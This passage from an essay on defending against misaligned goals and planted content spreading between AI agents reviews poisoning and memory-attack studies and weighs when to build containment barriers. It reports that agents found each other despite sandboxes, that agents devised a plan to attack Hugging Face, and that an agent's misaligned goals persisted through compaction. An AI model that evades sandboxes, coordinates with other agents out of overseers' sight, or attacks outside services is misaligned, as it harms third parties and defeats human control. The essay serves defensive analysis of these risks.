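Academic and security researchers were studying spread before the companies made these changes. Wu and colleagues at Tencent review much of this research. In *Agent Smith*, researchers put a manipulated image into one agent's memory and watched it spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs. *CORBA* used harmless-looking instructions to trap agents in endless, useless exchanges until they could no longer work together. *AgentPoison* and *MemoryGraft* attacked agents through the records they retrieve from memory. In work on defense, Huang and colleagues found that teams cope better with a faulty member when agents challenge each other's work or an inspector reviews their messages.

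Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite a list of failure modes unique to multi-agent systems that Hammond and colleagues compiled for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, encountered a related problem in its own testing with the agent whose misaligned goals survived compaction.

Some researchers work on defenses against spread, but most of the studies show only that an attack works or that a defense reduces it in a small simulated team. That isn't enough for a regulator or a company to decide how much to spend.

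### The case that current effort is enough

Computer security budgets already fund much of what defenses against spread require, under other names. Security teams separate networks, restrict credentials, keep logs and rehearse shutdowns for many reasons, and these measures also limit spread. Someone who counted only projects about "memetic spread" would miss nearly all of OpenAI's recent spending on such measures. This is a strong reason not to infer too much from the wording of company policies.

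The existence of familiar security controls is a weaker argument that spread needs no special attention, because a security team may ask the wrong question about them. OpenAI had sandboxes in July, and the agents still found each other. Reviewers who mainly want to know whether an agent can harm the outside world may approve a shared service without asking whether two agents could use it to exchange plans. Adding that question to an existing review would cost very little, so this part of the problem may need better direction more than a larger budget.

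Papadopoulos and colleagues make a second argument, concluding that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They argue that work against jailbreaks also helps defend against mind viruses and that a short warning stops most spread. They also give two reasons that concern attackers. A text that spreads takes considerable resources to develop and may fail on another model, and attackers usually have an easier option. In most of today's agent teams, compromising one agent already gives access to the machine they all share, so an attacker gains little by spreading further.

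The researchers expect this to change as companies give agents specialized roles. An attacker might be able to reach only the agent that answers public email, while the agent that can make payments is several steps away. If the content has to pass through three agents and succeeds with probability q each time, it gets through all three with probability q³. That is 12.5% if q is one half and 1.6% if q is one quarter. Greater resistance at each step therefore sharply reduces the chance of success, which favors training. An attacker who can try many times, or who has many routes to the same agent, would succeed considerably more often.

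The arguments about attackers also apply only to content that someone planted, whereas the agents themselves came up with the plan to attack Hugging Face. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that content which arises "in the wild" might succeed where theirs failed. Their agents also had little time and few tools. Their conclusion is reasonable for deliberate attacks in 2026, but it is much less reassuring about plans that agents develop themselves.

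### Building defenses now or later

Mallen favored restraint in 2025 because nobody knew what form long-term memory would take, and a defense built for one form might be useless for another. For example, a program that scans memory files for suspicious sentences can't read memory stored as numerical vectors. If the memory is in the weights, the developer needs a way to return to an earlier version of the model. Some weight updates may not work as memory at all. Mallen points out that when people decide which behavior to reinforce, the model has no intended way to pass information to its successors.

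The usual reply is that barriers are much harder to add once people depend on a network. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped many other research jobs until they met a tougher standard. It paused frontier training again in September and restarted on October 1. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new containment standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

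Acting earlier might also have taken a lot of work. An offline copy of the web takes work to build at any time, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centers off from outside networks carries heavy overhead. By waiting, OpenAI learned which channels its agents would use. It then rebuilt its systems in about three months, which suggests that late action is feasible for a company that controls all of its agents.

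A simple calculation brings these arguments together. Let c be the cost of building a barrier now, and suppose that building it later would cost k times as much. Let H be the harm done before a late barrier is ready, π the chance that the barrier turns out to be needed, and f the chance that one built now would still suit the systems in use by then. Building now is worthwhile if

c < fπ(kc + H)

Suppose a late barrier costs three times as much as an early one, and there is a 20% chance of needing it. If the early barrier is sure to remain useful, building it now pays off when the harm it prevents is more than twice its cost. If it has only an even chance of remaining useful, the harm must be more than seven times its cost. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the objections about obsolete defenses and late ones can both be right, for different defenses.

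A scanner for today's memory files has a low f, so waiting may be sensible. But f is close to 1 for separate credentials, records of which session read what, and the ability to suspend every agent at once, because none of these depends on how memory works. OpenAI has built something close to that suspension ability for its own research. The penalty for delay, k, is probably highest in networks that link several companies, because nobody there can order a general shutdown, and by the time a firebreak is added, customers may rely on the connections it would cut for their daily work.

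OpenAI's current approach protects least against spread between agents. The company relies most heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As the model reaches more people, the company relies more on alignment and controls built into the product. This order makes sense for a single model, but agents with different owners interact only after release. By then, any barrier to spread between them depends on cooperation among companies that each receive a small share of the benefit.

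Safety programs probably also neglect measurement, though correcting this would take fairly little extra work. OpenAI already runs teams of agents to test whether they can break through its barriers, and it could use similar teams for the population experiments that Wu and colleagues call for. The result would apply only to the environment tested, but even a rough value of R₀ would help a company decide whether to spend its next month of work on training or on the network. The company could repeat the experiment whenever the agents' memory changed, so the experiment would be unlikely to go out of date.
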